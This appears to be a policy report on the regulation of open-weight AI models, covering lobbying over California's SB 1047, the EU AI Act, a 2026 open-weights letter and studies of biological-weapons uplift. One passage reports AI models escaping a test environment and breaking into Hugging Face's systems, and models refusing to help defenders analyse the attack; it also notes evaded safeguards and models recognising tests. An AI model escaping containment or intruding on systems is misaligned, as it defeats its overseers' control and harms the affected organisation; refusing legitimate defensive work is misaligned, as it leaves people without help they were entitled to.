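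The sums have since grown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were also among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. This money came too late to affect SB 1047, but it may discourage legislators from proposing similar bills.

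Supporters of regulation had money and organisation too. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The center had already persuaded about 350 researchers, executives and engineers to sign a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, the signatories included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards.

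The opponents probably had more money, but the supporters had professional staff, wealthy donors and famous scientists on their side, and they won in the California legislature.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act is the best test of whether open-source advocates could change a law, because negotiators published successive versions of the text. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 placed duties on developers of foundation models, its name for large general-purpose models. It exempted open-source components but expressly denied that exemption to foundation models. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face and several nonprofit groups jointly asked for requirements that open-source developers could realistically meet.

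The governments of France, Germany and Italy went much further that November. They opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young developer of language models, Mistral (founded that spring) and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. The talks nearly collapsed over the issue before negotiators reached a deal in December.

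The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

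The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in many American proposals. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

Open-source groups therefore got something they had asked for. The three governments did not get their main demand, because the Act kept binding rules for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for the largest. The outcome was better for Mistral, because the models it had released by then were small enough to avoid the stricter rules.

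It is hard to tell how much of this Mistral achieved by lobbying. O had excellent access to the French government, but French ministers also wanted their country to have a successful AI company and may have needed little persuading. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on different grounds, saying that open releases already provide much of the transparency the documentation rules are meant to achieve. This is a sensible reason to waive paperwork but not safety tests, and the negotiators roughly followed that distinction.

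Mistral's campaign looked more self-interested after February 2024, when the company released its most powerful model through a hosted service, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. But the European case gives little support to the idea that lobbyists defeated a structured access mandate, because the main texts under negotiation did not contain one. The lobbying reduced the duties of open-weight developers, but the law would have allowed them to publish their weights even without it.

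### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047 came closer to a real mandate. Its opponents had a chance to influence it while the legislature was amending it, and again while the governor was deciding whether to sign it.

Critics of the bill won significant changes to it. Legislators narrowed the original shutdown duty after open-source developers objected. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and limited penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. The August amendments largely met both requests, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

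These changes are the clearest evidence of influence in the episode, because a later text met a specific request and the sponsor wanted to win over critics. They also made the bill more acceptable. Opponents who only wanted to protect open release had less to object to in August than in February, but most of them kept fighting.

On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Newsom. Lofgren led the group, which also included Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Roll Call, they argued that methods for managing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes in favour of hypothetical ones. They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to fully control what users did with their products. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi separately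 called the bill "ill informed".

The letter mattered because it made the veto politically easier for Newsom. A Democratic governor would have looked bad vetoing a popular safety bill only because venture capitalists had asked him to, but prominent Democrats from his own state had asked him as well.

### Disputed claims about the bill

Transformer accuses the bill's opponents of winning through "outright lies", and some of their claims were wrong. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". Earlier versions did require developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, so a developer could have faced criminal charges for deliberately lying, but not for failing to predict misuse. The August amendments removed the perjury provision.

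Li claimed that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development. This was a fair criticism of the February text, but not after legislators narrowed the requirement.

The dispute over technical standards is less one-sided. The House Democrats complained that the bill relied on guidance that did not yet exist. Transformer replies that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The bill told developers to consider applicable guidance, and NIST, the federal standards agency, had published a draft on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024. But the House members were right that the field had not agreed on how to test for these risks.

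Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, made the best argument for open-source developers. He told Roll Call that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable if someone else modified it and caused harm. This overstates the bill, because a developer that took reasonable care would have met its duty even if a disaster followed. But the duty also covered modified copies, so a cautious company might well have decided not to publish its model.

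Supporters, by contrast, understated what the bill would do. Transformer claims that it would "simply" have made companies' existing voluntary promises binding. The bill would also have required outside audits, imposed new duties on operators of computing clusters and let the attorney general sue for damages.

The reply that opponents won on argument is therefore partly right. They had a serious point about modified copies, which Surman made while still calling for AI regulation. But some of their most alarming claims were false, and the governor's explanation for the veto did not rest on their best argument.

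### Did Newsom adopt the opponents' reasons?

Parts of the veto message resemble the House Democrats' letter. Both expressed concern for California's economy and called for rules based on better evidence and closer attention to harms in actual use. But Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered too few models, and the companies opposing the bill were not asking for it to cover more.

Transformer considers this objection insincere, since a broader bill would have had even less chance of passing. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, gives some support to this suspicion because it did not extend SB 1047's stricter duties to smaller models.

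There is better evidence that the open-source campaign reached Newsom. At a technology conference less than two weeks before the veto, he said he worried that SB 1047 could have a chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. When he announced the veto, he named Li, a leading opponent of the bill, as one of the academics who would help the state develop guardrails for AI. His public statements don't show whether money and connections won the opponents his attention or he simply found their case convincing.

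Newsom may also have been inclined to veto the bill before anyone lobbied him. In 2023 he vetoed a bill to require human safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, though labour unions strongly supported it. If he generally resists new restrictions on technology, he would have needed less persuading than Transformer's account suggests.

The same lobby did not always win. Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 over its objections. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked him for choosing economic growth over "safetyism", but Newsom later signed SB 53 over the opposition of technology trade groups. In Washington, Andreessen Horowitz and several large companies supported a proposed ten-year halt to state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

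This evidence suggests that lobbying was an important cause of the veto, but probably worked by reinforcing doubts Newsom already had. Lobbying explains much less well why the bill did not ban open weights, because Wiener had publicly made that concession himself in response to a specific technical problem.

### How open-source developers changed a California law

A later dispute in California shows what open-source developers can achieve when no large company's business depends on the outcome. The state's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account, and to pass their age range to apps. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater 2026) explains that this makes sense for Apple or Microsoft but little sense for Linux, a free operating system with many versions, some of which are maintained by volunteers and have no central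 user accounts. The law also appeared to cover people who had only contributed code to such a system.

Open-source organisations, developers and users objected, and in 2026 legislators revised the rules through a follow-up bill. The revised text covers complete consumer operating systems and apps but not the software components inside them. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

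Here the developers identified a mismatch between the law and the way they worked, and legislators corrected it while keeping the rule for companies that could comply. This lends some support to the view that open-source advocates can win on argument. But legislators gave up little by exempting volunteer versions of Linux, because the age rule still covers most phones and laptops. Exempting open weights from a rule about dangerous models would be a larger concession, since it could leave out some of the models that most worry the rule's supporters. Slater also warns that getting such changes takes legal and technical expertise, which many open-source projects lack.

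### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The argument over open weights returned to Washington in the summer of 2026, with much larger companies involved. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced AI models before release. The order gave the government 30 days for each review. An earlier draft had given it 90, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* mentions lobbying calls from Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg before the White House withdrew that draft in May. Nobody has confirmed what they asked for, and a shorter review would have helped closed-model companies at least as much as open ones.

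In July an unnamed senior White House official did not rule out further action on Chinese open-source models, Semafor reported. Within days of Kimi K3's release in mid-July, there were reports that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter defending open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the weekend. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that carries the letter. They included Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits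 Microsoft with organising the letter.

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued against prohibition. They wrote that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a company might miss in a closed one. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", give researchers and start-ups more computing power, and pay for shared data and testing tools.

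Both sides could cite an incident from earlier that month, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were closed, which helped the signatories' argument that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines.

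### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Commercial interest alone cannot explain why. Critics pointed to it because Anthropic sells access to closed models and free alternatives threaten its prices, but OpenAI and Google also depend mainly on closed models, and they signed. Those two companies had released some smaller open-weight models, and both may have wanted to avoid a fight with customers, developers and an administration that favoured open models.

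Amodei replied three days after the letter appeared. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. According to Anthropic, he disagreed with two of their main safety claims, that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

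He also opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. He argued that a ban would protect AI companies from competition without stopping the criminals and terrorists who worried him, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called for tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy closed models by training on their outputs, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

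One would not expect this position from a company mainly trying to eliminate open competitors. It could still eliminate them if models with removable safeguards always failed the tests and failure prevented their release. Anthropic responded that release should depend on the test results, and it pointed to research on ways to make open models safer.

### Did the letter win an exemption?

On August 4, eleven days after the letter appeared, White House officials showed companies the finished review framework. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covered only closed models and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it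 as applying to models from American companies.

The timing makes lobbying look decisive. In the week before the meeting, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) reports that he also discussed open-source models with Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. The administration exempted open models days after Huang had argued for them at the highest level of government.

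But the signatories had asked the government not to ban or restrict open models. They had not asked for an exemption from a voluntary review, which does neither. Officials had been working on the framework for two months, according to Fortune (2026), so most of that work came before the letter. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 had already encouraged open models, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly championed them. Officials who already favored open models might have written the exemption without hearing from Huang.

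They also had practical reasons. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. It depends on cooperation from companies, which officials could not expect from Chinese laboratories. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, so a review aimed at the most advanced systems might have missed them anyway.

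Neither reason fully explains the exemption. An American company could submit an open-weight model for review before publishing it, just as OpenAI could submit a closed one. If open models fell short of the capability threshold, officials did not need to exclude them by name. The explicit assurance looks like an attempt to calm people who feared restrictions, including the letter's signatories. Lobbying may therefore explain the wording better than it explains the underlying policy.

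The open-source community did not control the process either. The preview largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Mitchell reported that officials also told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later, which suggests that the industry had not secured a firm promise that they wouldn't.

Nvidia had influence over chip export policy, but its access to the president did not protect it once the politics turned against it. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) credits Huang's personal lobbying with helping to bring about a major change in American trade policy. In November 2026, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Lutnick had held up new limits on the company's sales even though Trump had approved action three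 times. The delay helped Nvidia, whatever Lutnick's reasons. Days later, however, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

The government's drafts could show whether the letter or Huang's meetings changed the review framework. The administration said it would not publish the framework, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for a copy, but the final text alone would not settle the question. If a draft from before July 24 covered open models, lobbying probably got them removed. If it already exempted them, the letter's signatories were asking for protection that officials had already decided to give.

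## Did the evidence on marginal risk justify leaving weights open?

Opponents of the mandates also argued that nobody had shown that publishing weights made a catastrophe much more likely. Would-be attackers can already read scientific papers, search the web and question closed chatbots. If an open model gives them nothing more, a ban sacrifices the model's benefits without making anyone safer. The argument depends on how much danger open models add, known as marginal risk, and some of the most careful attempts to measure it concern biological weapons.

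### Six steps, applied to biological weapons

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure adapted from computer security. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in open models.

The analyst starts by specifying who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A government weapons laboratory has its own experts and would gain little from a chatbot, but a lone novice might need help at every stage, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it.

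Marginal risk is measured against the risk that exists without open models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a global database covering 50 years involved a biological weapon. The median death toll of those 36 was zero. This suggests that biological attacks are hard to carry out, although a few dozen small attacks are a poor guide to the chance of a very large one.

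The analyst then lists existing defences, which for biological weapons include criminal law, police work and the checks some companies make before selling synthetic DNA. Attackers also need a laboratory and the skill to work in it, and text cannot directly supply either.

The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step, by comparing what people can do with an open model to what they could do without it. The result depends on the baseline. An open model may let people do much more than they could with a search engine, but very little more than they could with a closed chatbot whose safeguards are easy to evade. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, because people have repeatedly got around their safeguards.

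In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily society could defend itself against the risk the model adds. Email filters catch many fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Biological threats are harder to defend against. Mouton and colleagues noted that a university laboratory might recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion to develop. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the assessment, such as how quickly models will improve.

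Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six, a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet. Because of these gaps, the six studies could not establish an added risk on their own, though they were not necessarily wrong.

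The framework does not always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such images much easier to produce, and victims had already suffered. The researchers also acknowledged that the framework provides no way to weigh a model's risks against its benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

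### The evidence in early 2024

Two experiments published in January 2024 addressed the gap at the fourth step by comparing people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet.

In RAND's exercise, 12 teams of three researchers role-played planning a biological attack. They worked from four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a terrorist group trying to destabilise a region. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Everyone could spend up to 80 hours on a plan over seven weeks.

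Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The overall "viability" score was the geometric mean of the two, or the square root of their product, which lowers the score of a plan that is weak on either measure. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

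The teams with language models averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the 12 plans was good enough to carry out. But with so few teams, the published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the exercise could have missed a moderate benefit. Differences between the teams' members seemed to matter more than access to a model. An extra team skilled at evading safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, though its plan received a less thorough review. Mouton and colleagues credited that team's success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers.

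The exercise is hard to apply to open weights because one of the models refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to ordinary web searches. Someone with the weights could have trained it not to refuse. The other model answered more readily, and its teams did slightly worse, so there is no sign that refusals had kept teams from a large benefit. Still, the exercise tested both models only as their developers had set them up, and a determined attacker with downloaded weights could modify them.

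Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being dangerous. The accompanying press release went further, concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, as Walsh (2024) noted in a critique for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The study compared 12 teams, and its failure to detect a difference among them cannot support such a broad claim.

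The other experiment was larger. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

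GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant under the stricter standard OpenAI applied because it had measured several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if they had assessed only total accuracy.

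This trial is more relevant to open weights than RAND's, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. An open model with its safeguards removed would behave similarly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals, which may be one reason they gained less. But GPT-4 was a closed model, more capable than most open models of the time, and the participants only wrote answers and did no laboratory work.

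OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. Scientists use it to avoid announcing effects that don't exist. In a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous model, missing a real effect could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

### NTIA's three options

These were among the few experiments available when NTIA wrote the federal government's main report on open weights. President Biden had ordered the report in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments before publishing it in July 2024.

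NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, which it defined strictly. A risk counted only if it was greater when a model's weights were public than when they were private, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models. When officials were considering restrictions, the risk also had to come from future models and go beyond what people could already do with published ones, since a restriction cannot recall those.

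NTIA said that risks meeting all these conditions were "difficult to assess based on current evidence". It was more definite about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, stating that no current model, open or closed, gave people any "uplift", or added ability, compared with information on the internet. OpenAI had measured a small gain but could not tell whether it was real, so its result did not show that there was no uplift. Elsewhere in the same chapter, NTIA described the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines as unclear.

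The report weighed three policies:

- **Restrict the weights.** The government could ban publication, control exports, license the people who receive weights or require staged release. This might keep dangerous models from terrorists and rival states. It would also hinder outside safety research and could drive investment abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the publication of weights.
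- **Monitor and prepare to respond.** Officials would track what models can do and act against specific dangers. This would preserve the benefits of openness while the government learned more, but it would be expensive, and companies might have to disclose sensitive information.
- **Accept or promote openness.** The government could leave the market alone or actively support open models through subsidies and purchasing. This would burden developers least, but officials would understand the emerging risks less well and have fewer ways to deal with them.

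NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at that time or that they never would be. It added that an immediate ban on publishing weights would make such evidence harder to collect, because researchers learn a great deal from open models.

The monitoring plan had three stages. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research and by encouraging audits and disclosures, or requiring them where appropriate. It would also set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights. Officials would then compare the results with thresholds for unacceptable risk, and track how long open models took to match the best closed ones. If models crossed a threshold, officials could restrict access to them or take other measures. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a short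 web summary, repeats that the government should keep the option of restricting "certain classes of model weights".

The plan was conditional, and much of it did not yet exist. The government still had to develop the thresholds, and NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Without that capacity, it might not notice when the condition for restrictions had been met.

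### Would stronger models change the answer?

The 2024 experiments tested models that were soon out of date, so a finding that GPT-4 gave little help with biological weapons is weak evidence about a much more capable successor.

OpenAI's assessment changed within 18 months. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By July, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached it. The company argued in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

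Researchers disagreed about how much had changed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Sara Hooker, of Cohere's research lab, and others, reviewed the literature and concluded that current models did not appear to pose an immediate risk. It described the existing studies as early, often speculative, or limited in their methods. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published this paper too, so it has published work on both sides of the debate. Brent and McKelvey relied on examples of what models could do, which can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot measure how much better a person does with the model than without it.

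Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later measured this in a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used, a common tool in gene therapy, is not known to cause disease.

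The researchers' main test, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), so the models made no detectable difference to this outcome.

Other results were more favourable to the models. Among people with access to a model, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the introductory one, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the people with a model reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined the data in a statistical model and estimated that having a language model made success at a typical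 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times.

The trial had too few successes to show much about the complete process. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to complete the three central tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

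A moderate effect could still matter if the harm were large enough. Suppose there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a man-made epidemic that killed a million people, or an average of 1,000 deaths a year. A model that made the epidemic 1.4 times as likely would add an average of 400 deaths a year. These figures are invented, and success at a laboratory task does not measure the probability of an attack, since almost nobody who could carry one out wants to. But they illustrate why a finding of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance about a rare disaster.

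Hong and colleagues tested closed models, so their results apply to open weights only indirectly. Like open models running on a user's own machine, the tested models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters companies use to block dangerous exchanges. But nobody had retrained them for laboratory work, as an attacker with the weights could. Participants also had trouble getting good answers. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may get better at questioning them. The researchers warned against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

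The objection about weak models is right, but it doesn't establish that strong models are dangerous. The best evidence from 2025 models points to a modest benefit for novices, much smaller than people had feared from tests of the models' biological knowledge. No comparable trial has tested experts, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

### When every release looks safe

Another objection is that if officials compare each new open model only with those already published, the added risk may look small every time, even as the total risk grows.

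Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, and officials block a release only if it beats the best open model by more than five points. The best open model scores 50. Developers then publish models scoring 54, 58, 62 and so on. Each is four points better than the last, so officials approve them all, and the eighth scores 82.

OpenAI's staff raised this problem about gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company published in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the model, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Of the studies described here, theirs comes closest to measuring how much risk publishing a particular set of weights would add.

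Wallace and colleagues found that even after OpenAI had modified its open-weight model to bring out its most dangerous abilities, the model was generally weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its high-risk level. It did better than existing open models on some biology tests, but other open models already came close. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese open model. It did no better than o3 on any cybersecurity test. They concluded that the marginal risk of publishing the model was small.

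OpenAI did not modify the rival open models as it had modified gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. In biology, however, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous requests, assuming that attackers could get around the public version's safeguards. If some could not, publishing gpt-oss added more to their capabilities than the comparison suggests.

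Wallace and colleagues cautioned that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. They recommended judging a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. NTIA had similarly rejected the argument that an unsafe open model becomes acceptable because equally unsafe ones exist. Yet its third condition encourages that reasoning by counting only what a new model adds to published ones.

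The marginal approach is correct for each individual decision, because blocking a model accomplishes little if a slightly weaker published one already gives attackers what they need. But each release lowers the apparent risk of the next, which makes the earlier decisions more important. A baseline that excludes existing frontier models, like the one in the Romney bill, would avoid this problem, but officials could end up blocking a model whose abilities were already widely available.

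### Evidence that arrives after publication

NTIA itself described the hardest problem for a policy of waiting. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Unless that changed, NTIA wrote, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after" a company had developed or released the dangerous models. By then, the company could still add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw the service, but it could not recall the copies of an open model it had released.

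NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. The best closed models usually come first, and NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years. A trial on closed models, like the one by Hong and colleagues, can therefore indicate what open models will later be able to do, which makes the lack of open-weight trials less serious. But this approach works only if someone runs the trials promptly and officials act on the results before open models catch up. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

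Developers can also test their own models before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But no American law required this, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in a favourable result. Testing before release also cannot anticipate everything users will do afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's safeguards, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It proposes predefined triggers for repeating the comparison. A repeat test could warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but the developer could not recall weights it had already released.

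The debate rests on a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues advised policymakers to consider new measures if research reduced the uncertainty and showed that the marginal risk was serious. On that view, people who want restrictions must first demonstrate harm. Advocates of restriction would reverse the burden for the most capable models, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo a release.

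The case for restricting weights before marginal risk is proven is strongest where the possible harm is very large, as with pandemics. It is weaker than it looks for models in general, because restrictions can also do harm that is hard to reverse, such as lost research and companies that never form. Nobody had measured that harm well either, and Kapoor and colleagues conceded that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented. Anyone who opposes restrictions because the evidence of risk is weak has the same reason to be cautious about claims of what restrictions would destroy.

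### Did the evidence drive the decisions?

Policymakers made some of the main decisions before the evidence was published, and others against the official interpretation of it. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act's exemption for open models in December 2023, a month before RAND and OpenAI published their results. California's legislature passed SB 1047 about a month after NTIA advised against restricting weights. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but did not cite NTIA's finding.

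In Washington, the evidence supported a position officials already favoured. NTIA (2024) announced its report under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and a fact sheet released the same day (NTIA, 2024) presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available. Both were much more favourable to open models than the report's finding that the evidence was insufficient in either direction. In the report, NTIA described its approach as following longstanding American policy in favour of wide access to digital technology.

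By default, anyone may publish software, and because the evidence was insufficient, that rule decided the outcome more than the experiments did. New medicines have the opposite default, because a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would have had to keep their most capable models closed until they had produced better studies.

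NTIA did take the evidence into account, however. The agency could hardly have recommended what it did if RAND's teams had written workable plans with a chatbot's help, or if GPT-4 had turned students into competent weapons designers. The experiments gave it good reason to reject an immediate ban like the one Gladstone AI had proposed, which would have covered models only slightly more advanced than GPT-4. But they were no basis for assuming that later models would be equally harmless, and NTIA did not claim otherwise.

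NTIA's recommendation made sense only if the government carried out the rest of the plan. Six months later President Trump revoked the executive order under which NTIA had written the report, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. OpenAI issued its warnings about biology that same summer. They concerned closed models, so they did not prove that existing open weights were dangerous, but NTIA's plan had relied on closed models for early warning. The next major Senate proposal, introduced by Hawley and Blumenthal in September, was a testing bill rather than a restriction on weights.

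The clearest case of evidence affecting a release is gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues reported that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it, but OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and stood to gain from the release. In November 2026, more than two years after NTIA called for better evidence, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with closed ones and other existing tools.

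## Could a mandate be enforced once weights leak or foreign firms publish?

Another objection is that a mandate would not work even if the danger were real. In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban on open weights. People who call such a ban unenforceable may mean that nobody can recall published weights, that private weights will leak, or that foreign developers will publish equally capable models anyway. Each claim is partly true, but some weaken a mandate much more than others.

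### Recalling published weights

Nobody seriously disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

A law against publishing dangerous weights does not depend on being able to recall them. Advocates want to act before release because nobody can act effectively afterwards. The inability to recall weights is an objection only to rules that take effect after publication, such as SB 1047's original shutdown duty.

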